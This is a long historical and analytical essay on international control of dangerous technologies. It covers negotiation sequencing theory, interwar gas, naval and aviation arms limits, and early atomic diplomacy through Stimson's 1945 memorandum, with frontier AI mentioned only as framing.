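# International control of dangerous technologies and the order of negotiations, from atomic energy to frontier AI

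## International control and the order of negotiation

International control means binding international regulation of a technology, by treaty or by an international body that inspects, licenses or owns it. Governments have attempted it since the late nineteenth century, most ambitiously with atomic energy after the Second World War. In recent years researchers and some officials have proposed it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Each attempt has involved choosing whom to negotiate with first. Starting in the autumn of 1945, American officials opened talks about the atomic bomb first with Britain and Canada, their partners in building it, then with the Soviet Union, the state most likely to build one next, and then at the United Nations, whose charter fifty states had signed in June.

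In the debates of the 1940s, "international control" was the usual name for the international governance of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who studied the atomic negotiations for lessons about later technologies in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, use the phrase to mean the effective regulation of atomic weapons and their underlying science and technology. This is broader than ordinary arms control, which caps or bans weapons but does not regulate mines, reactors and laboratories. Proponents in the 1940s wanted the broader scope because they thought a plain ban would give up cheap electricity and new medicines along with the bomb. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, find the same dilemma with almost all technology, as states want to curb a costly military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses. Voluntary codes and joint statements of concern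 do not count as international control here because they bind nobody.

### Partners and obligations

The order of partners is the sequence in which states come into a negotiation. Under "allies first", a state agrees on a position with its allies before it approaches its rival. Under "rivals first", the main competitors settle the core terms between themselves before others join. Under "broad membership first", talks open in a forum of many states, such as a world conference or a United Nations body. Real negotiations fit these labels imperfectly. A government may sound out its rival in private while its allies are still drafting, and a commission of a dozen states may make no progress until two of them agree. A useful way to classify a negotiation is by where the parties settled the core terms and who could still change them afterwards.

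The order of obligations is the sequence in which an agreement requires its parties to disclose, submit to inspection, stop or disarm, and it is separate from the order of negotiation. Two rivals negotiating alone can still deadlock over whether one must destroy its weapons before or after the other opens its mines to inspectors. The American and Soviet plans of 1946 clashed on this point, even though both governments put them to the same United Nations commission. Because "who goes first?" can refer to either order, a failure over obligations can easily be mistaken for proof that somebody chose the wrong negotiating partners.

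### Why sequence can change the result

James Sebenius, who teaches negotiation at Harvard Business School, considers the common advice to get one's allies on board first unreliable. The Program on Negotiation's *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers*, adapted from an article of his, describes an alternative called backward mapping. The negotiator lists the parties, their interests and what each would do without a deal, then estimates how hard each would be to win over and how much its agreement is worth. Next, the negotiator works out who defers to whom and who owes whom a favour. The negotiator then picks the hardest party whose agreement is essential and asks which earlier agreements among the others would make that party most likely to accept. The negotiator repeats the question for each of those others, working back to the present.

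His example is the coalition that the United States assembled after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Israel looked like its strongest ally in the region, but formal Israeli membership might have kept Arab states out. Washington therefore left Israel out, relied on its tacit support and started with other countries. The value of an early partner depends on how its agreement affects the choices of later ones, and a close ally can discourage them from joining.

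In talks on a dangerous weapon, the party whose agreement is essential and hardest to get is usually the rival. Sebenius's question then becomes whether a prior agreement among allies makes the rival more or less likely to accept. Either is plausible, since a bloc can leave the rival isolated and worse off if it stays out, but can also seem to be issuing an ultimatum, because the allies have already bargained over the terms among themselves and can no longer change them.

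Economists have looked for general rules about whom to approach first. Münster and Reisinger (2026) note that Sebenius collected cases, from land purchases to political endorsements, in which the organiser had to choose between starting with "harder" or "easier" players. An earlier paper by Reisinger and Münster, *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities*, models one principal who bargains separately with two agents, where each bargain may help or harm the agent outside it. The total surplus is highest when the principal starts with the stronger agent. The principal chooses that order if the bargains harm the outsider, but often prefers the opposite order if they help, which lowers the total surplus. Arms restraint seems closer to the second case, since a limit that one state accepts tends to make its neighbours safer too. A leading state would then have a private reason to start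 with its weaker ally, even where starting with its rival would do more good overall. This is at most a hint, because the model covers two separate bargains rather than a treaty that everyone must sign.

A different case for starting small comes from the study of international institutions. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) examine the standards an organisation sets for new members and the order and pace in which it admits them. They recommend beginning with the states most committed to cooperation and admitting others later. A small group of willing states can write more demanding rules than a body open to everyone from the start, which has to write rules its least willing members can accept. Latecomers then choose between joining on the founders' terms and staying out.

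Gilligan (2004) replied that the great postwar economic institutions did not grow this way. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade admitted India at independence, when India was among the most protectionist states in the world, and much of the agreement's later growth came from former colonies of members joining as a formality. The framers of the Bretton Woods monetary system wanted as many members as they could get. This objection concerns the history, so the logic of the argument may still hold. Applying it to weapons is more difficult, because states that cut tariffs among themselves gain immediately no matter who stays out, while states that give up a weapon may gain very little if the rival whose weapon they fear does not join. The states most eager for control also often have the fewest weapons to control.

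### An invented example

The order in which partners join negotiations can decide whether there is a deal. In a hypothetical example, the leading state's early concessions are rated from 0 to 10, where 0 means it gives up nothing until everyone else has complied and 10 means it gives up everything at the start. The leader will accept up to 6. Its ally, which relies on the leader's weapons for protection, will accept only up to 4. The rival demands at least 5.

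If the leader goes to its ally first and the two adopt a binding common position, that position cannot exceed 4, because the ally would refuse anything higher. The rival wants 5, so there is no deal, even though the leader and the rival could have agreed with each other.

If the leader goes to the rival first, the two can agree on any figure from 5 to 6. The ally dislikes all of these figures, so this approach works only if the ally would rather join a finished deal than be left out. If the leader needs the ally's uranium or its parliament's vote, the ally can still block the deal at the end.

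But if a united bloc frightens or impresses the rival enough to cut its demand from 5 to 3, negotiating with allies first produces a deal between 3 and 4, and the leader gives up less than it would have in talks with the rival alone. The result depends on how far the bloc lowers the rival's demand compared with how far it lowers the leader's limit. Here the ally lowers the leader's limit by two points, from 6 to 4. Because that limit was originally only one point above the rival's demand of 5, the bloc has to lower the demand by at least one point for any deal to be possible, and by more than two for the range of possible deals to be wider than it was without the bloc.

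If the leader only consults its ally, without making a binding commitment, its limit stays at 6 and it loses nothing by asking. A broad forum that decides by consensus multiplies the problem the ally creates, because each extra member may bring a lower ceiling or a higher demand. It may also put more pressure on a rival that refuses. The example does not show which effect is larger, and it assumes that all parties know each other's limits, which negotiators almost never do.

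### Inspection and secrets

No order of negotiation helps if there is no agreement that both main parties could safely keep. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers the best-developed account of why such an agreement may not exist. Arming is expensive, so rivals ought to prefer an agreement that saves money and leaves each with about the same bargaining power. The usual explanation for their failure to reach one is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections. But inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other's military secrets, a problem called the transparency-security trade-off.

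Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period the first state can try to arm in secret. A deal deters it from trying only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of one attempt and λ is the chance that it succeeds. G is what the cheating state gains by arming, compared with what it would get under punishment. S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides the costs of arming and conflict. τ is the chance that the watching state notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and δ < 1 discounts the future. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance, weighted by the chance that cheating is detected. Cheating is detected if the attempt succeeds, which nobody can miss, or if it fails and the watching state notices.

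The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If spies and satellites alone can reach this minimum, the parties can make a "closed" deal, without inspectors. Otherwise the deal must be "open," meaning that the arming state raises τ by admitting inspectors or reporting information. A security requirement sets a maximum, above which the watching state would learn so much that it would do better to break the deal and use its knowledge in a war or an arms race. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection works. Without this trade-off between transparency and security, some deal is always possible in the model, however great the temptation to cheat, because access can increase until cheating is no longer worthwhile.

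The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology and partly on what other secrets are kept at the sites to be inspected. Searches must be more intrusive when the items are small, quick to make at many sites, and hard to tell from civilian goods. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Fissile material is produced slowly, in a few large plants. Turning it into weapons is a small operation that a state could carry out at many military bases and pass off as conventional explosives testing.

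Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the programmes and protecting Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. This evidence supports Coe and Vaynman's claim that a trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting the regime shaped Iraqi behaviour. They also argue that the 2003 war would not have happened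 without this trade-off. That is harder to accept because, by their own account, the United States was also working to remove the regime, so verified disarmament might not have satisfied it.

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections to be less intrusive. In the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own soil. The eventual treaty relied on narrower access, including a sensor at one factory that could detect a banned missile leaving without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

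The trade-off affects both the order in which countries join an agreement and the order in which they carry out their obligations. Allies who already share secrets can inspect each other at little risk, so an allies-first agreement may look workable until the rival joins and inspection becomes riskier. A broad international body could act as a neutral inspector and report only on compliance, but both sides would have to trust it to keep spies out, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that international inspectors would. If one side must open itself to inspection before the other gives anything up, it gives the other a military advantage in exchange for only a promise.

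### Why history tests this poorly

There have been too few attempts at international control to compare how often they succeeded when they began with allies, with rivals or with a world forum. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the atomic negotiations of the 1940s as close to a single observation, in which one large shock could have produced a different outcome. They also judge that mistrust, clashing interests around the world and widely differing expectations were more than enough to cause the failure. If so, the negotiations might have failed whichever partner the Americans had approached first, and the failure is weak evidence about the order they chose. Coe and Vaynman's three settings cover almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, measured by spending, but they are still few cases, and were selected to study monitoring.

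States also choose the order of negotiation for reasons that can themselves affect whether talks succeed. A government that trusts its allies and fears its rival will tend to speak to the allies first, and the same fear makes an agreement with the rival unlikely in either order. Allies-first talks could therefore fail more often than rivals-first talks even if the order had no effect. The bias can also run the other way if leaders save direct talks for rivals so dangerous that no ally could help.

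Better evidence comes from studying how officials in each episode took in information, formed beliefs and made plans, as Zaidi and Dafoe recommend. For the order of negotiations, this means asking whether an agreement with one state changed what the next was willing to accept, and whether the leader could still abandon a position settled among allies when the rival objected. Historians have written far more about American decisions of the 1940s than about Soviet ones, so it is often hardest to recover the reasoning of the party whose reaction matters most to the theory.

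## Gas, warships and aircraft before 1945

Before 1945, governments tried to restrict poison gas, battleships and bombers in negotiations that ranged from talks among three naval powers to a conference of about sixty states. The largest meetings produced bans on the use of weapons. Only one agreement led great powers to destroy a large part of their arsenals, and it came from the smallest talks.

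### Bans on use

In 1899 delegates from twenty-six states met at The Hague at the invitation of Tsar Nicholas II of Russia, who wanted to halt the growth of armaments. They could not agree on any limit, but they issued declarations against some new weapons. One was a five-year ban on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons. Another banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Both applied only in wars among states that had accepted them. Neither provided for inspection or stopped anyone from developing the weapons.

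Before the second Hague conference in 1907, Germany declared itself "absolutely opposed" to discussing disarmament, and its emperor threatened to send no delegates if the subject came up. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, recalled this in a speech printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). The delegates renewed the balloon ban, but Germany, France and Russia did not sign it. On 22 April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres. German officials argued that this did not break the gas declaration because the troops had fired no projectiles.

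The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 closed that loophole by banning all use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It came out of a League of Nations conference on the arms trade. Its passage on gas largely repeated a treaty that five powers signed in Washington in 1922, which never took effect because France did not ratify it. States could still make and store gas, and many reserved the right to use it against an enemy that used it first. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the protocol. The armies in Europe mostly refrained from using gas in the Second World War, but fear of retaliation explains this at least as well as the law does.

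### The Washington Naval Conference

In 1921 President Warren Harding's new administration invited far fewer governments. The American delegation's report, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, says that on 8 July the State Department informally asked Britain, France, Italy and Japan whether they would attend a conference on arms limitation. Hughes later said that Harding would have liked to invite every power, but that the United States and these four countries controlled most of the world's armaments. With the agreement of the other four, the United States also invited Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Portugal, but only to discuss the Pacific and the Far East. New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922), recorded in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* that only the five naval powers sat on the committee that drafted the naval treaty.

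Three of those five were racing to build warships. The United States had fifteen capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers) under construction, Japan was building or ready to build fourteen, and Britain was preparing four of nearly 50,000 tons, each costing about £10 million. Yet the three rivals had all fought Germany, and Britain and Japan had been formal allies since 1902.

On 12 November Hughes opened the conference with a detailed plan instead of the welcome speech the other delegates had expected (*The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, The National Interest). He proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships and named the ships each of the three navies should scrap. The American list covered thirty ships, including the fifteen under construction, on which the United States had already spent more than $330 million. The British and Japanese learned the figures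 at the same moment, so neither could claim that the other had helped to write them. The historian Ernest May, in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), notes that the plan's instant popularity left the admirals at the conference powerless.

Hughes based the proportions on the navies' existing strength, counting partly built ships, which gave a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. Salmond pointed out that Britain would have received more than the United States if the proportions had been based on how much each power needed a navy, and less if they had been based on wealth.

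| Power | Capital ships to give up under Hughes's offer (tons) | Final treaty limit, capital ships (tons) | Final treaty limit, aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 845,740 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 583,375 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 448,928 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | Left for later | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | Left for later | 175,000 | 60,000 |

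Japan's naval staff wanted a fleet seven-tenths the size of America's, which it considered the minimum for defeating an American force that had crossed the Pacific. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, was more willing to compromise because he expected Japan to fall further behind in an unlimited race. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables to Katō, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for six-tenths if pressed.

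Japan received two things in return, the first of which was a freeze on bases. The treaty text, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States* (1922) under the title *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, bars new fortifications and naval bases on most of the three powers' Pacific islands. The United States could keep fortifying Hawaii but not Guam or the Philippines, and Britain could not further fortify Hong Kong. Without nearby bases, a fleet from Hawaii would have found it much harder to fight in Japanese waters. The National Interest concludes that the bargain left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite the lower ratio.

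The second was a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, which Hughes had put on the scrap list. Japan insisted on keeping it and scrapped the older *Settsu* instead. The naval history site Navy General Board traces five ships beyond Hughes's plan to this demand. To restore the balance, the United States completed two more battleships and scrapped two old ones, while Britain built two new ones and scrapped four. Britain therefore started building during the ten-year pause in construction that Hughes had intended. Three parties could make such adjustments fairly easily, but a larger group would have had more fleets to rebalance after each concession.

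The order of obligations caused much less trouble. Hughes had said that no naval power should have to make these sacrifices alone, and the treaty put all three on one timetable, so none had to disarm first and trust the others to follow. Each had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make its condemned ships unfit for war and eighteen months to finish scrapping them.

### France and the submarine

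Hughes had put off discussing France and Italy, explaining that the war had affected the strength of their fleets. By the time the conference turned to them in December, the three larger navies had agreed on their own figures. France asked to build ten new capital ships. Hughes appealed to the French prime minister, Aristide Briand, stressing how much the others were giving up. Briand accepted the low limit for capital ships but refused matching cuts in light cruisers, torpedo boats and submarines, which he called defensive. The French cabinet then said it could not go below 90,000 tons of submarines, the amount that Hughes's opening plan had allowed each of the two largest navies. Italy received the same battleship allowance as France. Neither country had to scrap a ship, and both could start building again in 1927.

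The British delegation wanted to abolish submarines, as did at least one American naval officer, Captain F. H. Schofield. Lillich and Moore's *The Use of Force, Human Rights, and General International Legal Issues* describes a draft in which he argued that abolition would barely change the relative strength of navies and would save money on anti-submarine vessels. Salmond reported that Germany had kept an average of only nine or ten submarines near the British coast at any one time during the war, and that Britain had needed at least three thousand vessels to deal with them. When abolition failed, Britain refused to limit the number of ships it could use against submarines. The final treaty therefore capped the size and guns of cruisers but set no limit on how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a state could build.

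Leaving France until later worked for battleships because Britain, the United States and Japan could accept any battle fleet that France was likely to afford. It failed for submarines because France's refusal to limit them changed what Britain would accept, which in turn changed the terms for everyone. Earlier talks with France might not have helped, since a weaker navy had good reason to keep a cheap weapon no matter when it was asked to give it up.

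The success with battleships does not prove that Hughes chose the best order, either. Gamble notes, in a dissertation on Britain's decision to accept equality with the United States, that scholars have emphasised Britain's economic weakness. All three governments wanted a way out of an expensive race, so they might have reached a similar agreement by negotiating differently.

The treaty was also easy to monitor. It required the parties to exchange the names, dimensions and construction dates of new capital ships but provided for no inspectors. A battleship took years to build in a large shipyard, so naval attachés and spies could notice an extra one. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this was a closed deal. A ship's exact tonnage was harder to judge from outside, and Italy and Japan later built cruisers that exceeded the 10,000-ton limit while declaring them compliant.

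The competition moved to cruisers. Hall (1982), in a thesis on interwar naval limitation, places the low point of Anglo-American relations after talks at Geneva failed in 1927. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept these limits. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

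May writes that sceptics of plans for atomic control in the 1940s cited the naval treaties as evidence that such agreements needed tight enforcement. The record only partly supports them. Inspectors could have measured the oversized cruisers, but inspection would not have stopped Japan from openly ending the treaty under its notice clause.

### Aircraft that could change sides

Hughes proposed no limit on naval aircraft. He explained in a note in his plan that a limit was not feasible because builders could readily adapt commercial aircraft for naval use. Salmond regretted the omission because the treaty restricted battleships but not the growth of aircraft, which he considered their most dangerous future threat.

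This problem was much worse for aircraft than for ships. An airliner of the early 1930s could carry bombs after modest changes, so abolishing bombers would have made civil fleets more important for war. Suppose one state has 200 bombers and 40 airliners, its neighbour has no bombers and 120 airliners, and a converted airliner is worth half a bomber. The first state begins with the equivalent of 220 bombers against 60. If both obey a ban on bombers, the first state has 20 against 60, so a rule that is the same for both has reversed the balance.

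Many supporters of a ban concluded that an international body would have to control civil aviation too. Zaidi (2021), in *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, traces this idea among British and American internationalists, who wanted stronger international organisations to keep the peace. They often paired such control with proposals for an international air force. Air power seemed to have policed large imperial territories cheaply, and they came to see it as the one weapon that could let an international organisation enforce law and police disarmament. However, the review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) points out that many early schemes depended on particular countries' forces, often those of the proposer's own country, flying under an international flag.

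Internationally owned airliners would still have to land, refuel and undergo repairs on some country's territory, and that country could seize them in a crisis. The designers of the Atomic Development Authority, a later scheme for international ownership, had to consider the same danger for atomic plants.

### The World Disarmament Conference

These proposals reached governments at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva on 2 February 1932 with about sixty states. On 5 February André Tardieu, the French war minister, presented a plan under which the League of Nations would run international civil aviation and take over the heaviest bombers. States that kept medium bombers, battleships or long-range guns would have to make them available to the League for action against an aggressor. Tardieu also proposed an international police force, compulsory arbitration and stronger guarantees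 of security.

France wanted security guarantees before disarmament, and Germany wanted the reverse. The Treaty of Versailles had left Germany without an air force while its neighbours kept theirs, and it demanded equal rights before it would discuss new guarantees. German officials saw the Tardieu plan as a way to preserve French superiority under the League's name. Germany, with no air force to give up, was ready to see military aviation abolished everywhere, but it opposed international control of civil aviation, where it had one of the strongest fleets in Europe.

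Britain and the United States did not want to commit their forces to the League as France asked. In June President Herbert Hoover proposed abolishing all bombers, but his government would not put America's large domestic airlines under an international authority. In November Stanley Baldwin, a senior British minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". *World police for world peace* (2009) records that he also spoke favourably, if without much hope, of abolishing the world's air forces and placing civil aviation under international control. Yet the draft convention Britain offered in March 1933 kept the right to bomb for "police purposes" in outlying regions, which meant parts of its empire.

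Most delegates could agree on the aim of banning bombing from the air. A resolution of July 1932 accepted such a ban on condition that governments first agreed how to enforce it, including rules for civil aircraft. They never agreed on those rules, so each government could support the ban without giving anything up.

Although many states attended the conference, a few powers did the main bargaining. Germany stopped attending in the summer of 1932 and came back only after the United States, Britain, France and Italy conceded in December that it should have equal rights within a system of security for all. Adolf Hitler became chancellor the following month. In the autumn of 1933 Britain, France and the United States agreed on a revised timetable. For about the first four years, inspectors would supervise armaments and Germany would remain under its existing restrictions. The heavily armed states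 would make their main reductions only after that. On 14 October, the day the British foreign secretary set out this plan, Germany withdrew from the conference and announced that it would leave the League.

The plan asked Germany to wait for years under inspection in return for promised equality. This order of obligations was a more serious obstacle than the powers' decision to agree among themselves before presenting terms to Germany. Even so, it may not have decided the outcome, because Germany was already rearming in secret and Hitler may have wanted a reason to leave. An offer of equality in early 1932 would have been a better test of the effect of sequence, since the German government then had more reason to want a deal.

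### The revival of 1944

The Second World War revived both aviation schemes. By early 1944 lawyers and planners were seriously discussing an international air force, and *Silicon Sovereigns* describes a detailed discussion of its merits at that year's meeting of the American Society of International Law. In August officials from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, on the organisation that became the United Nations. The Soviet delegation raised the possibility of an international air force, but interest had already faded. The negotiators settled on national contingents that members would make available to the Security Council under later agreements. Article 43 of the UN Charter called for those agreements "as soon as possible", but governments never concluded them.

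Britain and the United States, though close allies, disagreed over how to regulate civil aviation. Zaidi finds that proposals in both countries protected national business as well as peace. In Britain, the Labour Party published a pamphlet called *Wings for Peace*, but a powerful international organisation would also have shielded British airlines from American expansion. The United States expected to come out of the war with the strongest airlines, and most American internationalists joined officials and the industry in calling for light regulation and freedom of the air.

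British and American officials discussed postwar civil aviation in London in the spring of 1944 but did not reach agreement, and they resumed the argument that November at a conference of more than fifty states in Chicago. The Soviet Union did not attend. Australia and New Zealand proposed an international authority that would own and operate the main air routes, but the other delegations rejected it. The conference instead created the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets technical and safety standards but owns no aircraft. Governments negotiated most traffic rights in pairs, and Britain and the United States reached their agreement in Bermuda in February 1946.

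## Atomic energy, 1943 to January 1946: allies, then the Soviet Union, then the United Nations

In 1944, a few British and American leaders were making promises to each other about the atomic bomb, which most of their own ministers had never heard of. Neither government yet had a policy on international control, but one of the promises already required the United States to get Britain's consent before telling the Soviet Union anything about the bomb.

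### Promises to Britain

Britain was the first state to decide to build an atomic bomb, in 1941, when its scientists believed they were ahead of the Americans. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the British showed no enthusiasm when President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint project. A year later they found they could not spare the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot plant. By then the American Manhattan Project was far larger, and its managers saw little reason to share results. Prime Minister Winston Churchill pressed Roosevelt to reopen the exchange, and they signed an agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943.

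In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, the United States and Britain agreed never to use the bomb against each other. They also agreed not to use it against anyone else, or give a third party any information about it, unless both consented. Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain would get from atomic energy after the war. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would allocate scarce materials and settle disputes. Its American members were Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime science.

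The rule on third parties had a purpose beyond wartime secrecy. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control*, Churchill told Bush that unless Britain and America worked together, Germany or Russia might get the bomb first and use it for blackmail. He wanted the two countries to keep their monopoly after the war and use it to secure the peace.

In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up a joint agency, the Combined Development Trust, to buy uranium and thorium outside their own territories, mainly from the Belgian Congo. Brown writes that the two nations expected to corner the world's uranium, and that in early 1947 Britain was still receiving half of the Congo's shipments. Raw materials were an obvious place for an international authority to start, but the two governments most likely to propose one were already trying to buy up the supply.

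Roosevelt and Churchill met again in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. Their memorandum on "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the project, rejected a suggestion that they tell the world about the bomb to reach an agreement on its control (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). They promised that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. They also ordered enquiries into the physicist Niels Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians.

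Roosevelt did not show this memorandum to any of his advisers. After he died in April 1945, American officials could not find an authenticated text, so Stimson asked London for one. A trusted officer flew a photograph of the document out to Churchill, who enclosed it with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

Such private promises bound the two leaders more than their governments. Gustafson (2000), in *Atoms, Pounds and Poor Relations*, finds that none of President Harry Truman's advisers felt bound by them, whether they wanted an American monopoly or international control. During the war, though, the consent rule meant that Roosevelt could not properly raise the subject with Stalin without the consent of Churchill, who was firmly against it. Britain was like the reluctant ally in the earlier numerical example, except that it had obtained its veto before the Americans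 had worked out any offer to make.

### Bohr, Bush and Conant

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned about the atomic bomb project in Britain and the United States. He reasoned that the secret could not last, because physicists everywhere knew the underlying science. He also thought a secret arms race would follow the war unless the three main allies discussed control while they were still fighting together. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin that the bomb was coming, without explaining how to build it, and to propose talks before they used it. Telling him early would reveal little and might win some trust, whereas the same offer made after the bomb had destroyed a city would be hard to distinguish from a threat.

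Churchill met Bohr in May 1944 and, Brown reports, reproached his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, for bringing him. Roosevelt listened sympathetically when he met Bohr in August, but Churchill then persuaded him at Hyde Park to drop the idea. Churchill seems to have been more suspicious of Bohr than the Americans were. In a note of 23 September, printed as Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush wrote that he and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet about the project's more secret side.

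Churchill also overruled his own officials. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) shows that senior figures in London, including Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, tried during 1944 to discuss the bomb's use and its later control with Washington as a single question. When Anderson asked him to tell more ministers and the military chiefs about the project, Churchill wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?" Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister in July 1945, eleven days before Hiroshima, said that he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon. Britain therefore had no single view on whether to approach the Soviet Union, and its policy of silence depended heavily on Churchill.

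Bush came to a similar worry separately. On 22 September 1944 Roosevelt told him his ideas about postwar relations, but Cherwell was in the room, which made it awkward for Bush to disagree. Three days later Bush told Stimson that the president seemed to think he and Churchill could keep the bomb to themselves and use it to control the peace of the world. Bush feared this might drive the Soviet Union to extraordinary secret efforts and lead to a clash in perhaps twenty years. He thought a secret race would be less dangerous if all countries exchanged their science freely. He recorded the conversation in a second memorandum to Conant.

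At Stimson's urging, Bush and Conant then wrote a longer analysis. They estimated that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, and proposed that an international organisation oversee a free exchange of all scientific information. Its staff would have unimpeded access to atomic laboratories, industrial plants and military facilities in every country. They proposed a system that many governments would join, whereas Bohr had concentrated on an early conversation with one. Their inspections would have made the transparency-security trade-off acute, because access to every military facility exposes far more than atomic work. Neither Bush nor Stimson sent the paper to Roosevelt.

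In May 1945 Stimson formed an Interim Committee of senior officials to advise on the bomb and postwar policy. Those who advised the committee disagreed most about how long the American lead would last. Groves thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make secretary of state, wanted to press ahead with production and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. Waiting to negotiate made more sense on Groves's estimate than on Bush and Conant's shorter one, which proved much closer when the Soviets first tested a bomb in August 1949.

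In June the committee recommended that Truman tell the Soviet government about the bomb before using it, and perhaps suggest later talks on making it "an aid to peace". On 24 July, at the Potsdam conference near Berlin, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not say that it was atomic or mention talks.

Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so Bohr's proposal would have given away less than Churchill feared. But it might not have won as much trust as Bohr hoped, because Stalin also knew how long his allies had been hiding the work from him.

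### Stimson's memorandum

At Potsdam, Stimson doubted that a control system could work with a police state, and suggested that the United States consider using its monopoly to change the character of the Soviet government. By September he thought this would backfire, because the Soviets would resent any demand for internal reform and would be less willing to agree on anything else.

On 11 September 1945 Stimson gave Truman a different plan in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945). The United States would consult the British first and then make a direct offer to Moscow. Britain would back the offer, but the offer had to be recognisably American. Once the three had agreed, France and China could join, and the parties would then bring the finished agreement into the United Nations. This is a rivals-first order preceded by a consultation with an ally,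 and it would have left the Americans free to adjust the terms when the Soviets objected.

Stimson suggested the following terms:

- The United States would stop improving and manufacturing bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do likewise.
- It would impound the bombs it already had if the three governments agreed that none of them would use one in war without the consent of all three.
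- The three might also share future commercial and humanitarian uses of atomic energy.

The second term would have given Stalin the same veto over the bomb's use that the Quebec Agreement had given Churchill, even though only the United States had a stockpile. The obligations were mostly simultaneous, and nobody had to complete a stage of disclosure before the Americans stopped work.

Stimson reasoned mostly about how the offer would look to Moscow. Britain was already a partner in the bomb. If the Soviet Union stayed outside, he thought, it would face an Anglo-American bloc and would almost certainly begin a secret race to build its own bomb, which he suspected was already under way. He estimated that the Soviets would need between four and twenty years, but thought the exact figure mattered less than whether they would be "willing and cooperative partners" when they succeeded. He thought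 that negotiating on other subjects with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen their distrust.

Stimson was especially doubtful about starting with a large conference. He thought the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal from a group that included many small nations which had not shown power or responsibility in the war, and he expected the "loose debates" to put them off. He also thought that American prestige as the bomb's inventor gave the United States strong leverage, which a general international scheme would waste. He gave no direct evidence for his view of how the Soviet leadership ranked other states, but it fits fairly well with Soviet conduct at Moscow that December, when Molotov insisted on keeping the subject under the Security Council, where the great powers had a veto.

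Stimson admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith and might help Moscow get the bomb somewhat sooner. He justified the risk with what he called the chief lesson of a long life, that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". The memorandum contains no provision for inspection. A halt to bomb work would have been hard to check from outside, since the plants and the Soviet uranium mines were secret. Stimson may have meant to leave verification for the talks, but he did not explain in his offer how either side would know that the other had stopped.

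### The cabinet divides

Truman's cabinet discussed the plan on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. The Department of Energy describes the response as unenthusiastic. The plan centered on a direct approach to the Soviets, but the cabinet mostly argued about whether to share information. James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, thought the bomb belonged to the American people and that the government should not give it away without their approval.

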